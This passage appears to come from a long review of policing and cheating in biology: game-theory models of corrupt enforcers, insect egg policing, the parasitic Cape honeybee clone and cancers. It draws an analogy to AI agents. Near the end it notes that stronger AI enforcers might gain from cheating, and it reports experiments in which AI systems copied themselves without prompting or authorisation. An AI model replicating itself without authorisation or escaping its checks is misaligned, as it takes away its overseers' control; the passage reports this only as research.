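No other macaque took over the policing. Under Frank's formula, the strongest of those left should have done more, since each individual in that model adjusts its effort to its circumstances. Ten hours may have been too little time for the macaques to respond, or none of them may have had enough recognised power to intervene safely. Such power depends on signals that the animals exchange infrequently, and it changes slowly.

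The researchers checked whether a struggle for the vacant ranks could explain the disorder. In such a struggle, subordinates should attack their superiors more often and victims should fight back more. Instead, subordinates started fewer attacks on higher-ranking animals, and the proportion of victims that fought back hardly changed. The absence of one low-ranking female, whom vets had removed because of illness, had no comparable effect. But she is a poor comparison for three large males, so the experiment cannot completely separate the loss of their policing from the loss of their presence. It also involved only one captive group. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a few powerful enforcers can benefit a whole society, and that a society relying on them may have no replacements ready when they are gone.

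## What stops strong enforcers from cheating?

Frank's model predicts that the strong will do most of the policing, but it does not cover whether they will follow the rules themselves. A corrupt enforcer punishes others for defecting while defecting itself, and a strong one may have little to fear from anyone else. *Power and Corruption* (2011), by Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, models this situation and finds that corrupt enforcers can keep the rest of a population cooperating, as long as their advantage is not too large.

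### The corruption game

In their model, the corruption game, individuals meet in pairs and follow one of four strategies. Cooperators and defectors never punish. Cooperative punishers, or honest enforcers, cooperate and punish any partner that defects. Defecting punishers, or corrupt enforcers, also punish any partner that defects, but they defect themselves.

The table shows what the individual in each row earns in the simplified version of the game given by Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*. Two cooperators earn $R$ each. An individual that defects against a cooperator earns a larger amount, $T$, and the cooperator loses $s$. Two defectors earn nothing. An enforcer loses $c$ when it punishes a partner. An ordinary defector loses $p$ when punished, but a corrupt enforcer loses only $q$, and the difference between $p$ and $q$ represents the enforcer's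 power.

| | Meets cooperator | Meets defector | Meets honest enforcer | Meets corrupt enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | $R$ | $-s$ | $R$ | $-s$ |
| Defector | $T$ | $0$ | $T-p$ | $-p$ |
| Honest enforcer | $R$ | $-s-c$ | $R$ | $-s-c$ |
| Corrupt enforcer | $T$ | $-c$ | $T-q$ | $-q-c$ |

Strategies that earn more than the average become more common, through either inheritance or imitation.

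Suppose a population consists of cooperators and corrupt enforcers, and a few ordinary defectors appear. Defectors and corrupt enforcers gain equally from cooperators, so their payoffs differ only when they meet a corrupt enforcer. In that meeting, a defector loses $p$, while a corrupt enforcer loses only $q$ but loses another $c$ by punishing its partner. Defectors therefore fail to spread if $q + c$ is less than $p$. That is, enforcers must save more from lenient treatment than they lose by policing, or they would do better to defect without policing.

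Leniency also has a limit. When corrupt enforcers are common, a cooperator usually meets one and loses $s$, while corrupt enforcers that meet each other lose $q + c$. Cooperators survive only if $s$ is the smaller loss. Both groups can therefore persist together when

$$s < q + c < p$$

The next table shows this calculation for $T = 4$, $R = 2$, $s = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, the values Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin use in their simulations, with $p = 5$.

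| Punishment of corrupt enforcers ($q$) | Cooperators | Corrupt enforcers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | −0.70 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% (all defect) | 0 |

With equal punishment ($q = 5$), nobody has a reason to enforce and defectors take over. A little leniency keeps enforcers in the population, and most individuals cooperate. With more leniency, corrupt enforcers replace cooperators until none remain. The population then does worse than one of only ordinary defectors, because its members exploit one another and also use up resources punishing one another. Blages' *Egypt Week* (2011), a commentary by a colleague of Úbeda, compares this to governments, arguing that societies can tolerate some hypocrisy in their leaders but too much destroys collective action.

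Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán argued from this result that enforcers should always receive lighter punishment than other people. If that were right, societies with corrupt enforcers should cooperate more and be better off. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin cite studies in which corruption instead accompanied more crime, less trust and weaker economic development. These findings are correlations, but they give the policy no support.

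### A small payment to enforcers

Duéñez-Guzmán, one of the game's inventors, and Sadedin then looked for a way to make enforcers honest. In the original game, honest enforcers and cooperators earn the same when nobody defects, so chance can replace one with the other. Once a few defectors appear, the enforcers earn less than the cooperators, because only they give up some of their payoff to punish. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin added a small payment, $e$, which a cooperator makes to any enforcer it meets, honest or corrupt. Among humans, this could be a tax or the higher status people tend to give those who show anger at wrongdoing.

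Consider a population of honest enforcers, who all earn $R$. A cooperator that enters it earns $R - e$, an ordinary defector earns $T - p$ and a corrupt enforcer earns $T - q$. None of them can spread if $e$ is above zero and

$$p > T - R \quad\text{and}\quad q > T - R$$

Here $T - R$ is the temptation to defect, which is 2 in the example. With $p$ at 5 and $q$ at 3, honest enforcers earn 2, corrupt ones 1 and ordinary defectors −1. Corrupt enforcers still receive a lighter punishment than other defectors, but it exceeds what they gain by defecting. The average payoff of 2 is also more than double the best figure in the table above. If $q$ falls slightly below the temptation, a small minority of corrupt enforcers can persist among the honest ones.

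In the simulations, the payment $e$ is 0.01, a twentieth of the cost of punishing. Because it is so small, honest enforcers earn more than cooperators only while defectors make up less than about 5 per cent of the population. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the population's starting mix.

A population that starts with nearly all cooperators never reaches honest enforcement. Defectors earn much more than honest enforcers there, so they spread first, and the population ends in either general defection or corruption. General defection is always stable. Honest enforcement is also stable if both punishments exceed the temptation to defect.

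Surprisingly, up to 80 per cent of simulations that began with a population of corrupt enforcers ended in honest enforcement. This happened most often when punishments were harsh and nearly equal for enforcers and everyone else, not when corrupt enforcers were punished much more severely than other defectors. The payoffs suggest that when punishment is heavy, a corrupt enforcer loses more from meeting another corrupt enforcer than an honest one does, so honest enforcers can become more common even while corruption is widespread. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin conclude that a society might pass from cooperation to corruption and then, after a large and sudden change in punishment, to honesty.

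In this model, other enforcers deter an enforcer from cheating, and they must be able to make it lose more than it gains. The model sets this loss, $q$, in advance, and it does not vary with an enforcer's strength. If an enforcer can grow stronger, as AI agents can, $q$ might fall below the gain from cheating, and the condition for honesty would fail.

Honest enforcement can also collapse if some cooperators stop paying. In a population without defectors, these cooperators earn as much as the enforcers and can become more common by chance. Once nobody pays, the original corruption game applies again and honest enforcement disappears.

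### Can a powerful minority keep order?

The corruption game gives the same privilege to everyone who punishes, so the whole population can become corrupt enforcers. *Hypocrisy and Corruption* (Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues, 2018) instead varies how much individuals differ in power. In this model, powerful individuals can punish more readily and escape punishment more easily.

When differences in power were large, a powerful, selfish minority kept everyone else altruistic. When power was more equal, altruists punished collectively. In the corruption game, by contrast, a large advantage for enforcers ends cooperation. The results probably differ because power over others is relative, so in a very unequal population only a few can have much of it. A few corrupt enforcers can live off many cooperators, but if everyone is a corrupt enforcer, there is nobody left to exploit. Eldakar and David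 Sloan Wilson had earlier argued that defectors benefit from punishing other defectors because it leaves them more cooperators to exploit.

Cooperation can therefore survive large differences in power, but the enforcers that maintain it may not cooperate themselves. Such differences may also weaken cooperation that does not rely on punishment. In models where partners meet repeatedly and respond to each other's past behaviour, *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* reports less cooperation as differences in power increase.

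### Bribery and a second line of enforcement

Enforcers can also let others cheat in return for payment. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2014) models this with a central authority that accepts bribes. Five individuals, drawn from a population of 100, each decide whether to put one unit into a common fund. The fund triples and all five share it equally. Each unit contributed returns only 0.6 units to its contributor, so an individual does better by keeping its unit and sharing what the others put in.

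Some contributors, the peer punishers, pay to fine free-riders directly. Others, the pool punishers, pay 0.7 units in advance to an authority that fines everyone who hasn't paid it, including the peer punishers. Corruptors contribute nothing to the common fund and bribe the authority with 0.35 units to avoid the fine. There are also ordinary cooperators, free-riders and individuals who stay out of the game for a small fixed income.

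Without bribery, pool punishers take over, and they do so faster when the authority's fines are larger. With bribery, larger fines reduce the long-run share of the population that contributes to the common fund, from about 95 per cent under a weak authority to 49 per cent under a strong one. Peer punishers fall from about 93 per cent to 10 per cent, and corruptors rise from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. Pool punishers are the largest group under the strong authority, at 35 per cent, but the authority they fund no longer protects them.

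A strong authority does badly because its fines drive out the peer punishers, the only individuals who would still punish someone who had paid a bribe. The problem disappears when the model includes hybrid punishers, who pay the authority and also punish free-riders themselves. The authority does not fine them, so it can be strong without eliminating peer punishment. Hybrids then make up 96 per cent of the population, although they bear the costs of both kinds of punishment.

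Hybrids have the same weakness as honest enforcers in the previous model. When nearly everyone contributes, hybrids have almost nobody to punish and earn no more than pool punishers. Pool punishers can then become more common by chance, which lets corruptors and defectors return. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that institutions might prevent this by penalising people who pay their taxes but don't help with enforcement, much as some justice systems fine citizens who don't register for jury duty.

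The authority in this model has no interests and cannot decide to refuse a bribe or demand a larger one. The model therefore does not explain how a central enforcer might become honest, though it does support keeping a second, independent group of enforcers. It also does not explain why anyone would set up the authority, since peer punishment alone produces about as much cooperation.

### Do wasps and bumblebees have corrupt police?

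The tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris* is the usual animal example of corrupt enforcement. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks filmed eight undisturbed colonies for 16 hours each (*Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, 2005) and estimated that workers laid half of the male eggs. The queen and the workers removed 91 per cent of the worker-laid eggs within a day but left 96 per cent of the queen's eggs alone. The queen did about half of this policing and the workers did the rest. Both also attacked workers as they laid, stopping about a fifth of all attempts.

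Queens of this species usually mate once, so relatedness gives workers no reason to police one another. Wenseleers and colleagues suggested that some workers police for their own benefit. Empty cells are scarce in the nest, and a worker that eats another's egg can lay her own in the emptied cell. They proposed calling this "corrupt worker policing" and said the idea needed further tests.

There is little evidence that the workers who police in these wasps also lay eggs. Observers saw workers attack a laying nestmate 54 times, but in only five of those cases had they seen the attacker lay an egg shortly before. They generally could not tell whether the other attackers were layers. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin go beyond this evidence when they describe policing in the species as largely confined to queens and defectors.

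Bumblebees provide better evidence. Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, marked every bee in ten colonies of *Bombus terrestris*, whose queens also mate once. The bees ate about 93 per cent of worker-laid eggs. Of these, queens ate 49 per cent, workers seen laying ate 28 per cent and other workers 23 per cent. In a sample of dissected workers, 17 of 22 egg-eaters had active ovaries, compared with 36 of 96 workers not seen eating eggs.

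These results link policing to reproduction, as the idea of corrupt policing predicts. But five egg-eaters had inactive ovaries, so not every enforcer was breeding. Some of the five may have been preparing to breed. Zanette and colleagues think policing in this species began as competition among laying workers. If so, selfish enforcers can suppress nearly all of one another's reproduction, and the queen gets most of the benefit.

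### Honest enforcement in *Diacamma* ants

As an example of honest enforcement, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin cite an experiment by Kawabata and Tsuji on a Japanese *Diacamma* ant. When the researchers put ants with developed ovaries into established colonies, ants with inactive ovaries attacked them, so the ants punishing reproduction were not reproducing. *Diacamma* females all have the same body form, and the one that acts as queen differs from the others mainly in having mated. Honest policing among such similar animals fits the models in which equal power favours it.

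But an ant that polices now may lay eggs later. *A real-time feedback system stabilises the regulation of worker reproduction* describes how the queen and workers suppress worker laying in colonies of fewer than 100 workers, while larger colonies relax this control and produce males. Shimoji and colleagues reported in 2018, in an abstract that AntWiki reproduces, that workers' sons appear in these mature colonies. They had predicted the change from a model of relatedness and colony growth, in which workers gain by policing while the colony is still adding workers. Inactive ovaries in a small colony therefore do not prove that an ant will keep refraining from laying as the colony grows.

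Relatedness and colony growth also offer an explanation that doesn't require rewarding enforcers, as they do for honest policing in honeybees. The corruption game and the honest-enforcement model leave out relatedness. That makes sense for unrelated humans, but relatedness is one of the main influences on insect policing.

Animals therefore provide possible examples of both corrupt and honest enforcement, but these examples do not test the models' main predictions. The wasp and bumblebee studies do not report whether laying workers that police lose fewer of their own eggs than those that don't, which is the difference between $q$ and $p$. The *Diacamma* experiment did not measure any benefit that nestmates give to enforcers. A direct test would have to change how easily enforcers escape punishment and record whether they cheat more.

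## Where has suppression broken down, and why?

Corrupt police in wasp and bumblebee nests still destroy most of the eggs that other workers lay. Elsewhere, selfish lineages have escaped control altogether and have killed or taken over the bodies and colonies they live in. In some cases, the police do not recognise the cheat. In others, the cheat escapes from a group before dying with it, or outcompetes the parts that should restrain it. In the best-documented insect case, the police failed to recognise the cheats, and people then carried the cheats past the barrier that had contained them.

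### The Cape honeybee clone

Most honeybee workers can have only sons, but workers of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, which lives in the far south of South Africa, can produce daughters without mating. Biologists call this thelytoky. The egg goes through meiosis, but two of the resulting nuclei then fuse, which restores the second set of chromosomes. Thelytoky accounts for more than 99 per cent of Cape workers' eggs and less than 1 per cent of other honeybee workers' eggs, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*.

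In 1912, the beekeeper George Onions reported that dark workers had entered his imported Italian colonies and laid eggs while the queen was still there. Their daughters also laid eggs but did not forage, build comb or rear young, and the colonies dwindled and collapsed. *Anniversary of a beekeeper's discovery of thelytoky in Cape honey bees* (Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues, 2022) recounts his observations.

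In other honeybees, a worker that escapes policing produces a few sons, but a Cape honeybee worker produces daughters that are nearly copies of herself and can soon lay eggs of their own. Her lineage can therefore grow inside a colony much as a tumour grows inside a body.

In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape colonies north into the range of the savannah honeybee, *A. m. scutellata*. *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)* (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002) estimates that Cape bees took over 30,000 colonies, while Mumoki and colleagues cite losses of 50,000 to 100,000 colonies in 1993. A survey covering 2009 to 2011 found that South African beekeepers were still losing about 41 per cent of their colonies a year, with parasitic Cape workers as a significant cause.

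The parasitic Cape honeybees in the north all descend from one worker, as Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002) report in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*. The parasites' range now covers about 275,000 square kilometres, an area larger than the United Kingdom.

A takeover starts when a few Cape workers get into a hive. Some drift in by mistake, but others seem to search for hosts. In one experiment, researchers marked 12,034 workers from Cape, savannah and hybrid colonies. Ten days later, they found 579 in other hives at the same site and 89 at a different site. Cape workers made these longer journeys more often than the other two groups combined, and over 80 per cent of the Cape workers that made them came from a single colony.

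Once inside, the invaders keep away from the queen, get food from the host workers and develop their ovaries. They lay their first eggs on the outermost combs, far from the queen, and host workers feed the larvae more than their own. Foraging declines, fights break out and the queen disappears, though nobody has established what happens to her. By then the hosts may have reared 3,000 to 10,000 Cape workers, which do little of the colony's work. The colony dies after about nine weeks on average.

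### Why the hosts' policing fails

Martin and colleagues trace the parasitism to two abilities. The clone's workers activate their ovaries even when the host colony has a queen, and their eggs partly escape policing, since host workers remove fewer of them than of their own sisters' eggs. Policing may also be weaker in African bees to begin with. In tests on savannah and Cape colonies, about 20 per cent of worker-laid eggs remained after a day, compared with under 1 per cent in Ratnieks and Visscher's original experiment.

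Queens mark themselves and their eggs with substances from several glands. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* describes how Cape honeybee workers copy the secretions of three of these glands as a disguise. In the common wasp, a single hormone seems to control both a female's fertility and the signals on her eggs. A wasp worker with queen-like eggs would therefore probably smell fertile herself, and her nestmates might attack her. Honeybees seem to lack this safeguard, or Cape workers have escaped it.

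The same chemicals also give the invader power. Host workers back away from a Cape worker that smells like a queen, as they would from a real one, and her scent stops the colony from rearing a new queen when it loses its own. She is no stronger than the workers around her when she enters the hive, but if they fail to recognise her in the first week or so, she becomes very hard to remove.

Savannah workers have a much stronger incentive to police the clone than Cape workers have to police one another, so a lack of incentive cannot explain the hosts' failure. Savannah workers are not related to the clone at all, and its success destroys their colony. Within a Cape colony, relatedness gives workers no reason to police, because they are as closely related to one another's asexual daughters as to the queen's daughters. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002) tested three Cape colonies and reported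 in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)* that one did not police. But Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found that Cape colonies do remove worker-laid eggs, which suggests that policing has benefits apart from relatedness, such as keeping the colony efficient.

The hosts can also defend themselves. For *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, Neumann and Pirk (2019) put 50 young workers from the clone into each of four savannah colonies, along with 50 ordinary Cape workers and 50 unrelated savannah workers. They removed the survivors after ten days and repeated the test 36 hours later with new bees. The clone's average daily losses rose from 19.7 to 39.4 per cent, and those of the ordinary Cape workers from 16.8 to 31.4 per cent. The savannah workers' losses rose much less, from 13.8 to 21.3 per cent. A Cape worker needs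 about six and a half days to start breeding, and in the second round the hosts got rid of more than 90 per cent of the clone's workers within a day.

So the hosts can recognise the clone, and they seem to improve with experience. However, this evidence comes from only four small observation hives, and in another study half of the clone's workers survived being put into host colonies. Even the better result would leave a few invaders alive if 50 arrived at once, which may be enough, since a single worker founded the whole lineage.

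### How the clone escaped containment

Cape and savannah bees had lived next to each other long before 1990, with a stable zone of hybrids between them. Neumann and Hepburn suggest that the hybrids acted as a buffer because their workers rarely travel to distant colonies. After 1970, many beekeepers began renting out hives to pollinate crops and trucked colonies around the country, bypassing this zone. Two outbreaks in the 1980s were small and easy to contain, but the one that began in 1990 involved large numbers of Cape colonies.

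Ordinary hive management helps the parasites too. Beekeepers move combs between hives, and the smoke they use to calm a colony also lets invaders past its guards. Beekeepers who keep a few hives in one place have less trouble with the clone than those who move many hives around. South Africa has restricted the movement of both subspecies across the hybrid zone since February 1993, but by then the clone was already established in the north.

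This human transport may explain how such a destructive lineage can persist. The clone needs new hosts because a colony made up only of its own workers has too few bees doing the work. But a parasite that kills its host quickly has less time to reach the next one. The clone's workers are also worse at spreading than Cape workers from Port Elizabeth, in the subspecies' native range, because they behave so much like queens that they tend to stay on the comb. Crowded apiaries and moving hives provide the clone with new hosts despite these limits.

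Parasitic workers do less lasting damage in their native range. In *Social parasitism of queens and workers in the Cape honeybee*, Moritz, Lattorff and colleagues removed the queens from ten Cape colonies and kept destroying the replacements. From the fifteenth day on, the colonies reared 50 queens from the eggs of outsiders, which included both queens and workers, and 18 from the eggs of residents. A parasitic worker's daughter that becomes a queen can mate and produce ordinary workers, so the colony functions again under a new family. Researchers have not seen this recovery in the savannah colonies that the clone invades.

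### The clone's genetics

Aumer, Stolle and colleagues (2019), in *A Single SNP Turns a Social Honey Bee (Apis mellifera) Worker*, looked for the genetic cause of thelytoky. They compared 21 Cape workers that produced daughters with 21 that produced sons, all from the same queen. The two groups differed consistently in one gene on chromosome 1, where a change in a single letter of DNA alters a protein. Every worker that produced daughters had one changed copy and one ordinary copy, while all those that produced sons had two ordinary copies. Four workers from the clone also had one copy of each.

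This is an association, and when Mumoki and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2022, nobody had confirmed it by altering the gene. They described the findings on what controls thelytoky as conflicting. Earlier studies had pointed to a different gene, on chromosome 13. The change alone also cannot explain the whole invasion, because Cape bees in functioning colonies carry it too. The clone also needs its disguise and fast-developing ovaries.

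Asexual reproduction should weaken the clone over time. When two nuclei from the same meiosis fuse, a daughter can inherit two identical copies of a gene, and if the gene is harmful, no other version masks it. *Thelytoky in the honey bee* explains that the clone has still kept much of its genetic variation because the daughters that lose it die in every generation. Recombination, which causes the loss, is also rare in Cape workers. Benjamin Oldroyd and colleagues found 100 times as much of it in the asexual offspring of a Cape queen, according to *A single honeybee has cloned itself hundreds of millions of times*. Oldroyd calls the clone "a transmissible social cancer" and estimates that it kills about 10 per cent of South African colonies every year.

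### Anarchistic colonies

Honeybee policing can also fail against a colony's own workers. "Anarchy in the beehive" (Oldroyd and colleagues, 1994; discussed by Gadagkar in *More Fun Than Fun*, 2022) reported an Australian colony in which workers produced many of the males although the queen was present. Such colonies are rare, perhaps one in every 1,000 to 10,000. Only two, both Australian, had been recorded before "Anarchy in the UK" analysed a British one using 17 genetic markers.

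Like the Cape clone, anarchistic workers produce more of a queen's scent and lay eggs with queen-like chemicals on them. Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000), in *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, found that anarchistic colonies also discriminated less than normal ones against worker-laid eggs, including eggs from ordinary workers. Anarchy therefore combines better disguise with weaker policing, which may be why it is so rare. Workers that laid disguised eggs would still face strict policing in most colonies, and weaker policing would have little effect by itself because most workers don't lay.

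Anarchy also harms the colony. Workers from an anarchistic line bred by researchers did slightly less work than ordinary bees, which probably contributes to their colonies' poor survival. In the British colony, about half of the groups of full sisters were producing sons, and Chaline (2004) calculated that the workers as a whole passed on fewer of their genes as a result. Anarchistic workers produce only sons, so they can't build up a workforce of cheats as the Cape clone does, and selection between colonies can remove the trait.

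### Cancer inside a policed body

One of a large body's main defences against selfish cell lineages is inside the cells themselves. When a cell's DNA is damaged, a protein called p53 can stop the cell from dividing or make it destroy itself. About half of human cancers have mutations in TP53, the gene for this protein. Without working p53, a damaged cell can survive and keep dividing, and its descendants can accumulate further mutations.

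Few such escapes end in disease. Martincorena and colleagues (2018) found that mutant lineages had taken over much of the healthy human oesophagus by middle age. In older donors, between 12 and 80 per cent of cells carried mutations in one gene, NOTCH1. These lineages had outcompeted their neighbours without forming tumours. In mice, Colom and colleagues (2021) found that similar mutant lineages pushed out most microscopic tumours before they could grow. Competition among selfish lineages can thus protect the body by accident, as it protects a bumblebee colony when laying workers eat one another's eggs.

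The immune system provides a second line of defence. Cells display fragments of their proteins on surface molecules called MHC, and T cells kill those whose fragments look foreign or abnormal. This policing also affects which tumours survive. Shankaran and colleagues (2001) grew tumours in mice without working T cells and transplanted them into normal mice, which rejected about 40 per cent of them. Tumours grown in normal mice all survived the same transfer, apparently because the immune system had already eliminated those it could recognise.

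A successful cancer is thus stronger than neighbouring cells and hard to recognise. It gains these advantages one mutation at a time. Each mutation makes the next more likely by increasing the number of cells in which it could occur, but most cancers still die with their host.

### Cancers that spread between animals

A few cancers have escaped this limit by moving to new bodies as living cells. The oldest known is a tumour of dogs that spreads during mating. Genetic estimates suggest that it arose in a single animal between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago, and it now occurs on every inhabited continent. Its cells display very little MHC while the tumour is growing, but many dogs eventually mount an immune response and recover. The cancer therefore rarely kills, which gives it more time to spread.

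The facial tumour of Tasmanian devils, which researchers first saw in 1996, spreads through bites and kills nearly every animal that catches it. Affected populations have fallen by about 80 per cent. Siddle and colleagues (2013) found that the tumour cells have intact MHC genes but have switched them off. When the researchers treated the cells with interferon gamma, an immune signal, MHC reappeared on their surface. This explains the tumour's spread better than the earlier idea that devils are too inbred for their immune systems to tell another devil's cells from their own, because devils reject skin grafts from one another.

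Missing MHC also doesn't fully explain why devils fail to reject transmissible cancers, because a second such cancer, discovered in 2014, has cells that do display MHC. The versions these cells display most are common among devils, so the immune system may mistake the cells for the devil's own. A few devils have recovered from the first cancer, and the species has so far avoided the extinction that many biologists feared.

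Soft-shell clams on the east coast of North America suffer from a leukaemia-like disease. Metzger and colleagues (2015) showed that the cancer cells from different clams genetically matched one another but not the clams they came from. The cells had evidently spread between clams through the water. In 2016 the same group reported a cancer in one clam species that had originated in another. Clams have no MHC or T cells, so these cancers must survive in a new host by some other means, which is unknown.

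All these cancers needed a reliable route between bodies. Mating, biting and filtering seawater provide one, just as migratory beekeeping gives the Cape clone a route between colonies. Such routes must be uncommon, because ordinary cancers arise so often that transmissible ones would otherwise be common. Immune rejection blocks most of the lineages that do have a route.

### Takeover of the germline

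In the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*, foreign cells can take over reproduction without killing the body. The animal lives as a colony of genetically identical individuals that share a network of blood vessels. New buds replace the old individuals about once a week, and stem cells circulating in the blood help form the new individuals' gonads. When two colonies touch, they either reject each other or join their blood vessels.

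Stoner and Weissman (1996) used genetic markers to trace each partner's cells after colonies joined. Cells from one partner often appeared in the other's gonads, and in some cases they had completely replaced its germ cells. In those cases, the losing colony kept feeding and sheltering tissue that produced only its partner's eggs or sperm. In later experiments, the same lineages won repeatedly and their offspring inherited the ability. The winners therefore seem to be better competitors rather than relying on chance or disguise.

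Recognition still limits the damage before colonies join. Two colonies fuse only if they share at least one version of a highly variable recognition gene, so strangers seldom match, while full siblings usually do. A colony displaced by a full sibling still gets half the genetic benefit it would get from its own offspring, because its relatedness to the sibling's offspring is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Buss argued in the 1980s that such recognition systems evolved because of the danger of cell parasitism. After fusion, nothing seems to stop the stronger lineage. An animal that sealed off its germline early in development would not be vulnerable to this kind of takeover.

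### Do larger animals have stronger defences?

If every cell has some chance of becoming cancerous, animals with more cells should get more cancer. Suppose each cell has the same small lifetime chance $p$ of starting a tumour, independently of the others. An animal with $N$ cells then gets cancer with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

If a mouse has a 5 per cent risk of cancer, $Np$ is about 0.05. A human has roughly 1,000 times as many cells, which would raise $Np$ to about 50 and make cancer a near certainty, even before allowing for a lifespan about 30 times as long. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that humans do not get nearly this much cancer. This mismatch is called Peto's paradox, and the usual explanation is that large animals have evolved better defences.

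Elephants are the standard example of stricter policing, because their cells die after damage that human cells would survive. Abegglen and colleagues (2015) found that the elephant genome has about 20 copies of TP53, compared with one in the human genome. When they damaged the DNA of white blood cells with radiation, about twice as many elephant cells as human cells destroyed themselves. They estimated that about 5 per cent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people. But most of the extra copies are incomplete, and how much each contributes is uncertain.

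Bowhead whales, which can live for 200 years, seem to rely more on prevention. Firsanov and colleagues (2025) found that the whale's cells needed fewer mutations than human cells to become cancerous. But the whale's cells were better at repairing broken DNA, so they should acquire fewer mutations.

Researchers now disagree about whether larger species have a higher risk of cancer. Vincze and colleagues (2022) used records of more than 110,000 zoo mammals from 191 species and found no clear link between body size and deaths from cancer. Compton and colleagues (2024) examined about 16,000 post-mortem records from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. They found that cancer was somewhat more common in larger species and less common in those with longer pregnancies. Butler and colleagues (2025) studied 263 species from the same four groups, also found that cancer increased with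 size, and concluded there was no evidence for Peto's paradox.

These results contradict the claim that size has no effect, but larger animals still need better defences, because the increase is tiny compared with what the formula predicts for animals with thousands or millions of times more cells. Butler and colleagues found less malignant cancer in birds and mammals whose ancestors had grown large quickly, possibly because selection had strengthened their defences. Zoo records are imperfect, because captive animals often live longer than wild ones and many species have only a few dozen post-mortems. Defences probably do improve with size, though not quite enough to cancel out the extra risk.

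### The price of strong suppression

Treatment can add to the body's own policing, but it also selects for cells that survive it. As Cadotte notes, chemotherapy can shrink a tumour while drug-tolerant cells survive and cause a relapse, and antibiotics can likewise leave resistant bacteria behind. Resistant cells are often present before treatment begins. A tumour of a billion cells, about a cubic centimetre, takes at least a billion cell divisions to form. If one division in 100 million produces a mutation for resistance, about ten such mutations will already have occurred. The drug then kills the susceptible cells whose competition had limited the growth of the resistant ones.

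One response is to suppress the tumour less. In a small trial for advanced prostate cancer, Zhang and colleagues stopped giving the drug abiraterone whenever a blood marker of the tumour had halved, and resumed treatment when the marker returned to its original level. They aimed to keep enough drug-sensitive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones. In their 2022 report, the cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in 17 patients treated this way, compared with 14.3 months in 16 who took the drug continuously. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so other causes may explain part of the difference.

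This is compatible with the finding that policing of worker bees has to be nearly perfect, because a bee colony's next generation comes mostly from the queen. Near-perfect policing therefore favours families whose workers don't lay. In a tumour, the cells that survive treatment produce the whole next generation, so killing 99 per cent of the cells helps only if the remaining 1 per cent are no harder to kill.

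Strong suppression can also damage harmless parts. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's healthy tissue. The body kills many of the immature T cells that would do this and restrains others later, but about one person in ten still develops an autoimmune disease. Some cancer drugs work by removing these restraints. In a large trial for advanced melanoma, median survival was about 72 months for patients who took two such drugs together, ipilimumab and nivolumab, and 20 months for those who took ipilimumab alone. But 59 per cent of patients on both drugs had severe side effects, roughly twice the share among those on ipilimumab alone, and many of these side effects came from immune attacks on healthy organs.

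The same trade-off exists inside cells. Mice with an overactive form of p53 had far fewer tumours than normal mice, but they aged early and their lives were about a fifth shorter, apparently because their tissues lost the ability to renew themselves (Tyner et al., 2002). Other researchers gave mice extra copies of the normal p53 gene, and these mice also resisted cancer but aged normally. The gene was still under its usual controls, so it became active only when a cell was damaged. The harm may therefore come from policing at the wrong time rather than from the extra capacity to police.

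Chaline studied a honeybee colony with the same kind of fault. Colonies that permanently lose their queen normally stop policing and rear a last batch of males, but this one never stopped policing. Many workers laid eggs, but the colony reared none of them and died without leaving any males.

The table compares the main cases of escape.

| Case | Defence defeated | How | Stronger, or only unrecognised? | What happened to the host |
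|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape honeybee clone | Egg policing, the queen's control and the hybrid zone | Queen-like scents; transport by beekeepers | Unrecognised at first, then dominant | Colony dies, usually within months |
| Anarchistic honeybees | Egg policing | Queen-like eggs and less strict police | Unrecognised | Colony survives but does less well |
| Ordinary cancer | Cell death, limits on division and immune attack | Successive mutations | Both | Often dies, and the cancer with it |
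| Dog venereal tumour | Containment in one body and immune attack | Spread by mating; little MHC at first | Mainly unrecognised | Often recovers |
| Devil facial tumour | Containment in one body and immune attack | Spread by biting; MHC switched off | Mainly unrecognised | Nearly always dies |
| Clam leukaemia | Containment in one body and rejection of foreign cells | Spread through seawater; means of survival unknown | Unknown | Often dies |
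| *Botryllus* germ cells | Control of the colony's own gonads | Entry through joined blood vessels | Stronger | Lives on but may produce only its partner's offspring |

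## Do AI populations evolve in the way the comparison requires?

Natural selection produced the selfish elements described so far and most of the defences against them. Explanations based on natural selection apply to AI agents only if the agents also evolve.

Natural selection can occur without DNA, wherever things are copied, the copies vary, later copies inherit the variation, and the variation affects how many further copies are made. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out similar conditions in 1970. AI systems already meet each of them, but people usually control at least one step in the process.

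### How AI systems copy, vary and inherit

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, so a company can run thousands of identical copies. People normally start these copies, but AI systems have also copied themselves in experiments. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites one study in which systems did this without explicit prompting and another in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves.

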